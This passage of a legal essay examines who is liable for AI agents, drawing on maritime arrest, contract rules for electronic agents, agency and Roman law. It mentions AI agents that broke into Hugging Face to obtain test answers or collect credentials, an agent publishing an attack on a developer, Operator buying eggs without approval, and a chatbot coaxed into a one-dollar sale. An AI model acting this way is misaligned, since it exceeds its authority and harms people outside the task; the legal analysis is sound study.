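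The medieval sea laws known as the Rôles d'Oléron had a rule for unexplained collisions. If a moving ship struck one at anchor, and its master and crew swore on the Gospels that they had not done it on purpose, the two sides split the damage equally. Even the innocent ship had to pay, to discourage people from leaving a rotten old vessel in the way of a better one. An autonomous ship has no crew to swear, but an equal split would still be a cheap way to settle a collision whose cause is hard to find in the software.

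In 2023 the IMO group drafting a code on autonomous ships agreed that every such ship should have a human master who is responsible for it, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master may be on shore but must be able to intervene. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary version of the code in 2026 and make it compulsory from 2032. This is a safety rule and doesn't settle who pays for a collision, but it does mean a court can examine the conduct of a named person, and MJ Rathbun had no such person.

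### Proposals to sue AI agents

Most of the proposals concern agents that have no owner or whose owner can't be found. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. They argue that a court should be able to proceed against the AI as it would against a ship, by seizing its working capital or "arresting" its core software. Like Story, they justify this by necessity, and they say the law on ships never depended on believing that ships are conscious.

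A simpler rule would require every AI agent to have a responsible human or company. Leibo and colleagues object that owners die or hide, and that an owner who can be found may escape liability by arguing that the AI's decisions were unforeseeable. The second objection is weak because strict liability would deal with it. The first is stronger because the people most likely to break a registration rule are the ones victims would need to find.

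They also write that a court can sell a ship "or its cargo" to pay a judgment. Courts usually release innocent cargo, though, as the *Malek Adhel* shows. The distinction would matter for AI agents that handle other people's money. If an agent pays the suppliers of forty restaurants and defames one of the suppliers, its fees are like the ship and the restaurants' money is like the cargo. If a court seized the whole account, the restaurants would pay for the agent's wrong.

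*How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) reaches a similar idea through court procedure. Under existing rules, if a robot counts as property, the victim may have to pursue an owner far away, but can then reach all of the owner's assets. If it counts as something like a subsidiary company, the victim can sue close to home but can recover only what the robot has. The paper proposes a new kind of jurisdiction over robots, "in robotam", which is meant to give victims both advantages. Someone hit by a self-driving delivery truck could sue where the accident happened, and then seize the truck or take a share of its future earnings.

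The proposal covers only robots with bodies. One reason is that people can't avoid meeting trucks on the road, whereas they usually choose to deal with software online and can agree in advance where to sue. That was reasonable in 2018, but it no longer holds for Shambaugh or Hugging Face, neither of whom chose to deal with the agents that harmed them. The other reason, which is still good, is that trucks are easy to count, while it is unclear whether a voice assistant on a million phones is one thing or a million.

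Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would rather find a new owner for an AI that nobody can trace to its creator. If the AI sits on a private server that only one firm uses, it should belong to that firm, much as bees belong to the owner of the land where they settle. If it is on a commercial cloud service, it should belong to whoever first gains decrypted access to it, like a wild animal that a hunter catches. The new owner would be responsible for the AI and pay tax on its income. If an AI is harmful or worthless, the government or a charity could offer a bounty for its capture. American hacking law would have to change first, since it forbids much of what people would do to capture an AI.

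Fagan also has a good argument against making the AI itself the defendant. An AI with legal personality could do what a dishonest human owner would do: create hidden AIs, have them do the work and collect the money, and leave nothing in its own name.

The proposal leaves unclear who pays for harm the AI did before its capture. If the captor takes on old claims, nobody will want to capture an AI that has done serious damage, but if those claims lapse, the victims get nothing. The last two steps of the *Marigold* case would solve this. A court would sell the captured agent free of earlier claims, pay the captor a reward from the price, as maritime courts do for people who save a ship, and give the rest to the victims. This assumes that somebody would buy the agent.

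Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that being sued in its own name does not make a thing responsible. They point out that the American government has sued 422 casks of wine and a consignment of Mrs Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, and nobody concluded that these goods had duties. Such a case lets a court decide who gets the property when the people with an interest in it are absent or unknown, and the ruling binds all of them.

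English and European lawyers now understand ships this way too. *The China* is harder to explain on this view, because the court held the ship liable but not its owners. But the owners still lost the money, so holding the ship responsible in effect made innocent owners pay up to its value. The objection therefore holds. It also means that a court can seize an AI agent's assets without making the agent a person, so Idaho or Utah could allow such suits without changing their statutes against AI personhood.

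### Arresting MJ Rathbun

Of the three cases, Shambaugh's is the one the ship model should suit, because maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship first and deal with the owner later. But it is unclear what a court officer could have seized.

Seizing the software would fail, as would handing it over under the Roman rule on animals, because the owner could keep a copy. A software agent also has no single location where a court could seize it, as a ship can be seized in port. Its model may run in one country, its notes may be stored in a second and its posts may appear in a third, and each court has power only over what is within its territory.

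A server is a physical object, but it usually belongs to a hosting company and may hold other customers' data, so seizing it would be more like arresting the dock than the ship. An order telling the hosting company to stop running the agent makes more sense, though a copy could start up elsewhere.

An agent's cryptocurrency wallet might hold something of value. The American government has brought a civil forfeiture case against about 69,370 bitcoins, but it controlled them only because the hacker who held the key had agreed to give them up. If an agent holds its own key, a judgment against the wallet will not unlock it. Some digital currencies are easier for a court to reach, because the companies that issue them can freeze them. In any case, nothing in Shambaugh's account suggests that MJ Rathbun had any money.

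The remaining option is to act against the agent's account. MJ Rathbun needed one to submit code to Matplotlib, and the site that runs such an account can close it or hand it over. Domain name law offers a precedent. Since 1999, an American trademark owner who cannot find the person behind an infringing domain name has been able to sue the name itself, in the place where its registry is located, and have the court cancel or transfer it. This works because each name is unique and one organisation controls the list, which is also true of an agent's account. Taking away MJ Rathbun's account would have stopped the agent from using it to publish more about Shambaugh, but there would have been nothing to sell.

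Suing the agent would not have forced its owner into court either. The company in Panama appears because it wants its ship back. The person behind MJ Rathbun would have lost only a free account and a few weeks of an experiment, and could have opened another account the same evening. Shambaugh would have done better to use the ordinary American procedure of suing an unnamed "John Doe" and asking the judge to order the website or the model's developer to reveal who was using the account. Suing the agent adds something only when their records don't identify that person.

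Suing an agent in its own name would add much more if there were something held in that name to claim against. Websites could require a deposit of, say, $5,000 before letting an unsupervised agent post in public. Shambaugh could then have claimed against the deposit without learning who had paid it, and the owner would have had a reason to come forward and contest the claim. Few hobbyists could spare that sum for an experiment, but an insurer could put it up for them, as insurers already do for ships, and charge more for an agent that publishes things no human has read.

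## Electronic agents in contract law

The rules on fire, animals and ships long predate computers. In the 1990s, legislators began to write contract rules for software that makes deals without human review. These rules mostly decide who has bought what from whom.

Lawyers usually explain a contract as an agreement in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. Suppose a bakery's stock program detects that flour is running low and orders two tonnes from a mill, and the mill's program confirms the order. If the baker and the miller are both asleep and neither knows about the order, it is hard to see what they have agreed on.

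Courts in England, America and Singapore decide what people agreed to by asking what each side's words and conduct would have meant to a reasonable person on the other side, rather than what each side privately intended. Someone who signs a contract without reading it therefore usually has to keep to it. Lord Denning applied this approach to a machine in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a case about an automatic car park. He held that the owner of such a machine makes an offer by keeping it ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 an English judge extended the reasoning to a program that issued insurance policies, and held that insurers had to honour policies they did not yet know about.

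But the owner of a ticket machine has already decided what to sell and at what price. If a program chooses the supplier, the quantity and the price, its owner's act of switching it on is much harder to treat as agreement to whatever it buys.

### The American statute

The American rule on electronic agents is in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to adopt. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which also applies in New York.

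Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without review by an individual. An online store's ordering system qualifies, and most AI shopping agents would too. In their official comment, the commissioners classify the electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, so the person who uses it is responsible for the results.

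In the comment, the commissioners assumed that a program could only do what its programming allowed. But they thought that within the Act's useful life programs might learn from experience, rewrite their own instructions and "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. A court could include programs that learn, or it could decide that such a program is no longer a tool. Including them makes more sense, because a program outside the definition would also fall outside section 14, and the commissioners wanted to remove doubts about contracts that machines make.

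Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a human being can also form one. According to the commissioners' comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. So the bakery has bought the flour, and the baker cannot refuse delivery on the ground that everyone was asleep when the contract was formed.

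Section 10, on errors, is narrow. It lets an individual cancel if they make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, and the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it.

According to the official comment, the section's right to cancel covers only errors that individuals make, and the general law of mistake governs errors by the electronic agent. The Future of Privacy Forum's article on AI shopping agents, *From Chatbot to Checkout*, reads the section more broadly than the comment allows, as a right to cancel an agent's purchase whenever the user had no opportunity to prevent the error.

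### Thirteen trades in Singapore

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the best-known case on how the law of mistake applies to trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making there, continually placing offers to buy and sell so that other users could always trade. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new offers, and no warning appeared because the alert was switched off. Over the next six days traders gradually used up the old offers.

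By 19 April so few orders were left that Quoine's system calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans. They had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, so the system automatically bought ether for them at the best available price and paid in bitcoin.

That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its software normally calculated prices from the other offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm, had programmed it to quote 10 bitcoins for one ether if there were too few offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoins, for about 3,092 bitcoins. One of the two customers owned only about 13.5 bitcoins.

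Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the customers' mistake made the trades invalid, but the judges rejected this argument by four to one.

In Singapore, a mistake by one side makes a contract void if the mistake concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. If the other side merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. In this case, nobody on either side knew that the trades were happening.

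The majority dealt with this by looking at what the programmer knew and intended. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so B2C2's software did what Boonen had told it to. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen, when he chose the fallback price, knew or should have known that only somebody making a mistake would accept it, and meant to exploit that mistake. They would also have counted anything that he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades. But Boonen had known nothing about Quoine's failure and had added the price mainly to keep the software running, so the trades stood. The majority also thought that the customers' mistake was about how reliably the exchange worked, not about a term of the contracts.

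Lord Mance, a retired British Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He thought the majority's approach left out the circumstances in which the trades took place. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew those circumstances would have thought of the trades. This was easy to answer, because Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and did not think that people who use them accept the risk of every obvious malfunction.

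The majority's best argument is that the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a chance to check the terms before a trade went through. Other people rely on completed trades too. Before Quoine cancelled these, B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges. Quoine could also have protected itself. It had posted a notice on its website reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but failed to make the notice part of its contract with users.

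Lord Mance replied that the law of mistake has always helped people who could have written a better contract, and that a court can refuse to undo a trade if doing so would hurt third parties. His view is more convincing when the price is 250 times the market rate. At three times the market rate, reasonable traders might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, and the majority's concern for certainty would be a stronger argument.

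### When the program is not deterministic

The majority's rule dealt with deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". AI agents built on language models are usually not deterministic, and nobody programs their individual purchases.

Suppose a Lisbon hotel's pricing software drops a zero and offers rooms at €18 a night instead of €180. A travel agency's AI agent writes in its log that the price is probably an error and that it should book quickly, then books 200 nights. The agency's staff learn of this a week later. If an employee had booked the rooms believing the price was probably an error, the hotel would have had a strong claim to get out of the contract.

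The engineers who trained the model are the nearest equivalent to Boonen, but none of them thought about hotel prices in Lisbon. They also work for a different company, so it would be odd to attribute their knowledge to the travel agency.

The agency's staff wrote the instructions and could have set a rule about suspicious prices. But if only their knowledge counts, the agency can keep every bargain of this kind and has an incentive never to read the logs. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik raised a similar objection after the trial in *Quoine*, that automated traders might escape the law of mistake altogether. The majority's focus on the programmer largely answers this for software like B2C2's, but the objection still applies in the Lisbon case.

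The log looks most like a human buyer's state of mind, but the law does not attribute knowledge to a tool. A court could still use the log as evidence of what the agency would have found if it had checked.

Lord Mance's test makes this search unnecessary because it doesn't depend on who wrote the program or how it works. Any reasonable travel agent who saw a room at €18 in a hotel that charges €180 would have suspected a missing zero. The test therefore suits AI agents better than the majority's rule does.

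### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written rules that are close to Lord Mance's approach. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2024) adopted in July of that year, applies to any computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Under Article 1, the system may be deterministic or not, so the Model Law covers AI agents.

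UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the model law explains that the text does not call such systems "autonomous" or refer to their "decisions" because both words might imply that a system has a will of its own. The model law refers to "actions" instead, and the guide treats a system's output as the result of a process that some person has put to use. This keeps arguments about personhood out of a trade statute. It doesn't make AI more predictable, and the guide treats unpredictability as the main difference between AI and other automated systems.

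Article 7 sets out whose action an automated system's action is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", which the guide takes to mean the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known what the system was doing, and cannot disown an action just because it was unexpected.

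Attributing an order to the bakery under Article 7 is usually only the first step in deciding liability. Other rules determine whether the bakery has to pay for the order or can get out of it. Article 10 prevents the bakery from excusing a breach of the law merely on the ground that it used an automated system, much as California's AB 316 does for defendants in AI cases.

Article 8 offers a way out of surprising actions. The other party cannot rely on the action if two conditions hold:

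1. The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

UNCITRAL put article 8 in square brackets, which means that a country can enact the rest of the model law without it. The drafters generally thought that existing law could deal with unexpected results and that a special rule might interfere with that law, but some countries might find one useful. The parties can also agree that article 8 will not apply between them.

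In the Lisbon case, article 8 would probably release the hotel. The travel agency could reasonably be expected to have known that the price was wrong, so the hotel would not have to prove what any particular person or program knew.

*Quoine* would be harder to decide under article 8, which does not specify when the other party should have known. B2C2's staff were not watching during the trades around midnight, but they realised at once the next morning that something had broken. The two sides could repeat much of their argument about timing. B2C2 could also argue that the exchange's rule on irreversible orders was an agreement to exclude article 8.

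A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly recommended that all states consider the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL designed it to supplement its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which more than 90 states had enacted by the time UNCITRAL adopted the new one.

### Fowler's eggs

The American Act and the model law give nearly the same result for Operator's order, but small changes to the facts would make the results differ. A court applying the American Act would take four steps.

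1. It would ask whether the transaction was automated. It is enough that one side's orders do not normally go through human review, which was presumably true of Instacart.
2. It would ask whether Operator was an electronic agent. Operator placed the order without anyone reviewing it, although OpenAI had designed it to ask first.
3. Under section 14, the two systems could make a contract without Fowler's knowledge.
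4. Under section 9, the order is Fowler's if it was his act, which includes the acts of his electronic agent. But the Act has no test for whose agent it is when one company runs the system and a customer gives it a task.

Fowler could make a good argument from the official comment on intention but would probably still have to pay. OpenAI had programmed Operator to ask before buying, and Fowler was using it to search, so neither the programming nor the use shows an intention to buy eggs. But Instacart received an order from a logged-in customer with a saved card, and courts tend to protect a seller who reasonably relies on appearances, as they do under the rule of apparent authority when a human agent oversteps instructions.

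Section 10 would not release him, because he made no error of his own in dealing with Instacart's system. The general law of mistake would not help much either, because $13.19 was a lot for a dozen eggs but hardly enough for Instacart to suspect that something was wrong.

Article 7 of the model law also makes Fowler the buyer, and does so more directly. He could argue from the words "for that purpose" that he had used Operator only to search. But he had started it, and the eggs were for him. OpenAI controlled many of the settings but was not using Operator to buy eggs. If article 8 applied, Fowler would meet its first condition, because OpenAI had told users that Operator would ask for approval. He would not meet the second, because nothing about an order for a dozen eggs suggested that the customer did not expect it.

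The table adds two invented variations. In one, Operator orders 400 dozen eggs. In the other, it orders one dozen but sends the shop a signal that it only has permission to search. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that can transmit the limits of an agent's authority to a shop.

| Order | American Act | Model law without article 8 | Model law with article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dozen, $13.19 | Fowler probably pays | Fowler probably pays | Fowler probably pays |
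| 400 dozen, $5,276 | Depends on the state's law of mistake | Fowler's order, but national law may release him | Fowler can probably refuse |
| One dozen, with a "search only" signal | Fowler has a strong argument that there is no contract | Fowler's order, but national law may release him | Fowler can probably refuse |

The difference is clearest in the order for 400 dozen. Under the American Act, Fowler would have to fit the case into the law of mistake, although he had no belief about the order because he did not know it existed. A court that reasoned like the majority in *Quoine* might say that he was mistaken about how Operator worked, not about the terms of the sale. Article 8 does not require a mistake. It is enough that he could not have expected the order and that the shop should have realised this.

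### Terms for businesses

Businesses can agree on their own rules instead of waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that proposes legal reforms, is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for this purpose. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, a working draft of 28 May 2026 that the institute has not yet approved, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) explain that legislation will probably take time and that legislators may have more urgent priorities.

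Under the draft, a company normally bears the legal effects of what its automated system does. The parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which they can define in one of three ways:

- an action outside the limits or purposes that the contract sets for the system
- an action that the parties could not reasonably expect
- an action that departs from the limits or objectives that the user set

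Suppose a cable maker limits its AI agent to orders of at most 50 tonnes of copper, and the agent orders 500 tonnes from a trader. If the contract contains the same limit, the order is an unexpected outcome under both the first and third definitions.

The draft has four options for what happens next. Under option A, the cable maker is not bound. Under option B, it can object promptly, and the two companies review the order and may agree to drop it. Under option C, the cable maker gives prompt notice that it either rejects or accepts the order. Under option D, the order stands unless the cable maker gives prompt notice of rejection.

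None of these options depends on whether the trader could have noticed the error, so they put more risk on the trader than article 8 does. Options C and D also let the cable maker wait briefly to see which way the price of copper moves, then keep the 500 tonnes if it rises or reject them if it falls. The word "prompt" limits this, but the price can move a long way in an hour, so the parties would be wise to set a deadline in minutes. They could avoid most of the problem by having the trader's system refuse any order above 50 tonnes.

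For consumers, the institute adopted separate model rules on digital assistants in 2025. These cover both the contract under which a company supplies the assistant and the purchases the assistant makes. The American Act and the UNCITRAL model law do not regulate the supply contract, which matters most for Fowler's complaint against OpenAI.

### Strangers and providers

The American Act covers records and signatures in dealings between people, and the model law covers the making and performance of contracts. Neither deals with harm to strangers, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company had not agreed to, or the article that MJ Rathbun published outside any contract with Shambaugh.

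The American comment that a person's actions include those of their electronic agent concerns the attribution of electronic records and signatures in transactions. It does not create a general rule about wrongs, so it does not by itself establish LASST's allegation that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did.

A legislature could still borrow the idea. UNCITRAL suggests that the model law's principles may offer guidance on liability outside contracts. If a statute applied article 7 to break-ins, the agents' attack would count as an act of the person who used them, which is roughly how Rabbi Yohanan treated fire. But article 7 deliberately leaves out the user's state of mind, so a claim under a law that requires a knowing intrusion would need a separate rule about whose knowledge counts.

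The user's claim against the company that supplied the agent is also left to other law. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers manage their risk with disclaimers, confirmation prompts, purchase limits and logs of the agent's actions. A disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user might fail in an American court as unconscionable. Fowler could fairly argue that OpenAI broke its promise to ask before buying, but he would have to deduct the eggs' value to him from his claim.

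## Employees, human agents and Roman slaves

The rules on employees and legal agents assume that the person makes decisions, whereas UNCITRAL's model law avoids using the word "decision" for what a program does. Anyone who hires a salesman or instructs a broker wants that person to use their own judgement, and the law has had to settle who is liable when that judgement is poor. Roman lawyers had the same problem with slaves, whom they classed as property but who often ran their owners' businesses. Employees, human agents and slaves are closer to an AI agent than fire, animals or ships are, but the rules for all three assume that a human being does the choosing.

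### Consent, control and loyalty

Under the standard American definition, in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a person becomes a legal agent only if both they and the principal agree to the arrangement (quoted in Kolt 2026, *Governing AI Agents*).

Suppose a collector asks a dealer to buy a painting at auction for up to €50,000, and the dealer agrees. The dealer has actual authority to bid up to that sum and to do whatever bidding reasonably requires, such as registering for the sale. If the dealer wins the painting within the limit, the contract is between the collector and the seller, and the dealer is not a party to it. The dealer also owes the collector loyalty, and so may not take a secret commission from the seller.

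Now suppose the collector has told the auction house that the dealer buys for her. On the morning of the sale she phones the dealer and lowers the limit to €30,000, but the dealer bids €45,000 and wins. The auction house could not have known about the call. She has to pay €45,000 because the dealer had apparent authority, which comes from what the principal has led the other side to believe. She can then claim her loss from the dealer. If she had never told the auction house anything, she would not have to pay, and the dealer would owe compensation for claiming authority they did not have.

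Either way, a dealer who exceeds their authority ultimately pays. That part of the system cannot work with an AI agent, which has no money and owes no duties.

### When an employer pays

Vicarious liability usually covers only wrongs committed by employees. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, quotes the *Restatement*'s test, under which a legal agent counts as an employee if the principal decides how the work is done, or is entitled to decide it. A bakery can therefore be liable for harm its driver causes, but normally not for harm caused by the independent plumber who mends its sink. Because the right to control is enough, a bakery that never checks on its driver is still the driver's employer.

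The employee must also have done the wrong in the course of the job. In *Joel v Morison* (1834) an English judge told a jury that a master would not be liable if his driver had gone off "on a frolic of his own". Judges have disagreed ever since about where the job ends.

In 2014 Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues on the internet. He had access to the data through his work, but he leaked it because he resented a disciplinary warning. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business.

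An American court took a broader view in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968). A sailor came back drunk to a Coast Guard ship in a floating dry dock in New York and, for no known reason, turned some wheels on the dock wall. Water flooded the dock's tanks, and the ship slid off its blocks and partly sank. Although turning the wheels did not serve the Coast Guard's interests, Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable, because sailors go ashore and drink, and the damage they do on the way back is a characteristic risk of running a ship.

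Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. If they were employees, they would have been doing their job in an outrageous way, and OpenAI would be liable under either approach. The agents that dropped the task and collected credentials for the group look more like Skelton. But Skelton had a grievance and a life outside work, while any goals an AI agent pursues outside its task come from its training and instructions. Friendly's question suits software better, and a break-in is a highly characteristic risk of hacking tests.

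### Two German rules

German law gives a company's customers more protection than it gives strangers. If a worker for a removal firm in Cologne drops a customer's piano and then backs a trolley into a passer-by's bicycle, the customer is better protected than the passer-by.

The damage to the piano comes under section 278 of the German Civil Code. A person who uses a helper to perform an existing obligation, usually a contract, is liable for the helper's fault as for their own, so the firm has to pay however carefully it chose the worker. The damage to the bicycle comes under section 831, which covers harm to people to whom the firm owed no such obligation. The firm is liable unless it proves that it chose and supervised the worker with proper care, or that the damage would have happened anyway.

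German judges have often tried to avoid applying that defence. In a 1911 case, a department store customer asked to see some linoleum, and a careless assistant let two rolls fall on her and her child before she had bought anything. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held that her visit had already created a relationship similar to a contract, so section 278 applied and the store could not rely on its careful choice of staff.

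Section 278 is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires fault by the helper, and most German lawyers think that software cannot be at fault. Section 831 is easier to extend to them because it requires only that the helper caused the damage unlawfully, though a court would still have to accept the AI agent as a helper. Even then, the company could avoid liability by showing that it had picked a well-tested model and monitored it.

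### The slave's fund

The jurist Gaius classed slaves as both persons and things. He wrote that all human beings are either free or slaves, but he also listed slaves among the kinds of property that needed a formal ceremony to transfer.

A slave could not own anything or be sued. Whatever a slave acquired belonged to the master, but at first the master did not owe what the slave had promised in return. Sellers therefore had good reason to refuse slaves credit, so Roman magistrates gave creditors several claims against the master. How much the master owed depended on how far he had involved himself in the slave's dealings.

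The most distinctive claim concerned the *peculium*, a fund that the master legally owned but the slave managed. Suppose a slave called Stichus trades in cloth with a fund worth 100. He owes 40 to his master, 70 to a wool merchant and 50 to a dyer, a total of 160.

If the master let Stichus manage the fund, he was liable only up to its value, and he could first deduct what Stichus owed him. That leaves 60 for creditors who are owed 120. The first creditor to get judgment took what there was, so if the merchant is quicker, the dyer gets nothing. If the master knew that Stichus was trading with the fund, he lost this priority and had to share the trading stock with the other creditors in proportion to their claims. Everyone then gets 100/160, or 62.5%, of their claim. If the master had appointed Stichus to run his shop, he owed the shop's debts in full.

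| What the master did | Master recovers | Merchant gets | Dyer gets | Master pays beyond the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let Stichus manage the fund | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Knew that he traded with it | 25 | 43.75 | 31.25 | 0 |
| Appointed him to run the shop | 0 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

A master could not escape by emptying the fund, because anything he had taken out dishonestly still counted towards it.

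In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), the Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo suggested a digital version of the *peculium*. An AI agent that trades would have its own portfolio to cover its obligations. Its actions could not ruin its user, and the people who dealt with it would know what assets backed its promises.

This works reasonably well for contracts. If an agent with €100,000 runs up debts of €160,000, its creditors lose €60,000, but they could have checked the size of the fund beforehand and asked for a higher price or a guarantee. Hugging Face could not have done so, because it never agreed to deal with OpenAI's agents. The Romans did not use the fund for such cases either. When a slave stole or injured somebody, the master had to pay or hand the slave over, as with an animal. If the master had known about the wrong and could have prevented it, he had to pay in full.

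The Roman system also relied on the slave's own interests. Slaves sometimes bought their freedom with the *peculium*, so Stichus had a reason to look after his, and the master could punish him if he did not. An AI agent has no reason to preserve its balance unless someone trains it to value one, so the digital fund would protect creditors but would not by itself make the agent careful.

Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, draws a different lesson from the Romans, arguing that software needs only enough legal capacity to do for its user what a slave did for a master. It could make contracts on its user's behalf, and its misconduct would count as a helper's, making the user liable. It would not own property or have rights for its own sake. This would close the gap in section 278 because a court could find misconduct by the software itself, though the court would still need a standard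 for judging that conduct.

### The dispute over AI agents

DeMott, the reporter and so principal drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, thinks agency law as a whole is the wrong law for agentic AI. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), which Mik reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), she calls agentic AI "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". She argues that it cannot consent, has no assets, and does not become a person because it can work unsupervised. She warns that borrowing only parts of agency law could separate its terms from the rules that give them meaning.

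She makes a partial exception for apparent authority. Suppose a hotel presents its chatbot as the place to arrange refunds but secretly limits it to refunds of £50, and the chatbot promises a guest £200. The hotel should have to honour the promise because it gave the impression that the chatbot had the authority to make it.

Mik doubts that the exception is needed, because if the chatbot is a tool, the hotel is already responsible for its output. She also doubts that it fits, because apparent authority requires the guest to see two parties, a principal and an agent, and most people who use a company's website see only the company. The *Moffatt* tribunal took the same view of Air Canada's chatbot.

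Mik is probably right about websites, but apparent authority, unlike a crude tool rule, protects only reasonable beliefs. In December 2023 somebody persuaded a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. No sensible buyer would believe that the dealer had authorised that sale. Ordinary contract law gives the same result without relying on agency.

Lior defends the employer analogy in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She accepts that AI systems are instruments and should have no rights or duties. Her argument starts from the fact that they cannot pay. When an agent has no money, the law holds the person behind it responsible, and she thinks every other comparison, from animals to products, leads to the same result. She borrows an example from Jack Balkin of Yale, the golem, a clay servant in Jewish legend whose damage is the responsibility of the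 rabbi who made it.

The employee analogy is a good argument for making somebody pay, but it gives less guidance on when they should. Lior wants strict liability, while an employer pays only if the employee has done something wrong. If victims must show that the AI did something wrong, courts have to decide what counts as wrong for an AI. If they don't have to, the rule is ordinary strict liability, and comparing the AI to an employee adds little except an exclusion for acts outside the job.

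In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay want to keep the benefits of both positions. AI systems would remain things, but courts would attribute what they do to identifiable human principals, using the existing rules on agency, employment, companies and electronic contracts. The main obstacle is intent, but they argue that the law has never needed to know anyone's actual thoughts to establish it. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced a man's agreement to sell his farm although he said he had signed it as a joke. Companies can also be convicted of crimes that require intent, although they have no minds.

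This argument is persuasive where a statute or settled rule already attributes the conduct, as with the bakery's flour. Elsewhere it requires courts to apply rules about persons to something that is not a person, a step DeMott rejects. The "identifiable" condition is also demanding, as Shambaugh's case shows.

Other writers use agency law only to identify problems. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Agency law raises the questions of how much the agent must tell the user, which methods the user has actually authorised, and whether the agent may pass work to other agents. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work. Principals control human agents with pay, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit, which may do little to control systems that act very fast, on a large scale and for reasons nobody can interpret.

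In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai, a lawyer, and Riedl, a computer scientist, are more hopeful. They use agency law to identify harms and look for engineering that avoids them. Much online commerce runs through APIs, the fixed channels by which one program sends requests to another, and an API can refuse an order that exceeds a limit. Desai and Riedl also find that developers' training methods neglect loyalty and conflicts of interest, and want developers to address both.

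Limits at the API are a good idea for agents that use one, but Operator did not need an API because it typed and clicked in a browser as a person would. Barriers did not stop OpenAI's test agents. Such safeguards reduce the number of accidents, but somebody still has to pay for those that happen.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

An AI agent owes no duties, so on a strict reading it can never commit the kind of wrong for which an employer answers.

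In the English case *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a wife was injured at work through the carelessness of her husband, who had the same employer. Wives could not then sue their husbands for negligence, but the Court of Appeal still made the employer pay. Lord Justice Denning explained that an employer is liable for failing to see that its own work is done carefully. On that view, the employer's liability depends on the employee's conduct, even if nobody could sue the employee. The case is only a partial precedent for AI, because the careless employee was a person.

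A court could fill the other half by judging conduct from the outside, as negligence law already does with people. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured her instructor, and the court held her to the standard of a competent driver although she was doing her best. Gervais and Nay cite Ian Ayres and Balkin, who see two ways for the law to deal with actors that have no intentions. It can hold them to such standards or ascribe intentions to them. For an AI agent, the judge would ask whether a competent person doing the same job would have done what it did.

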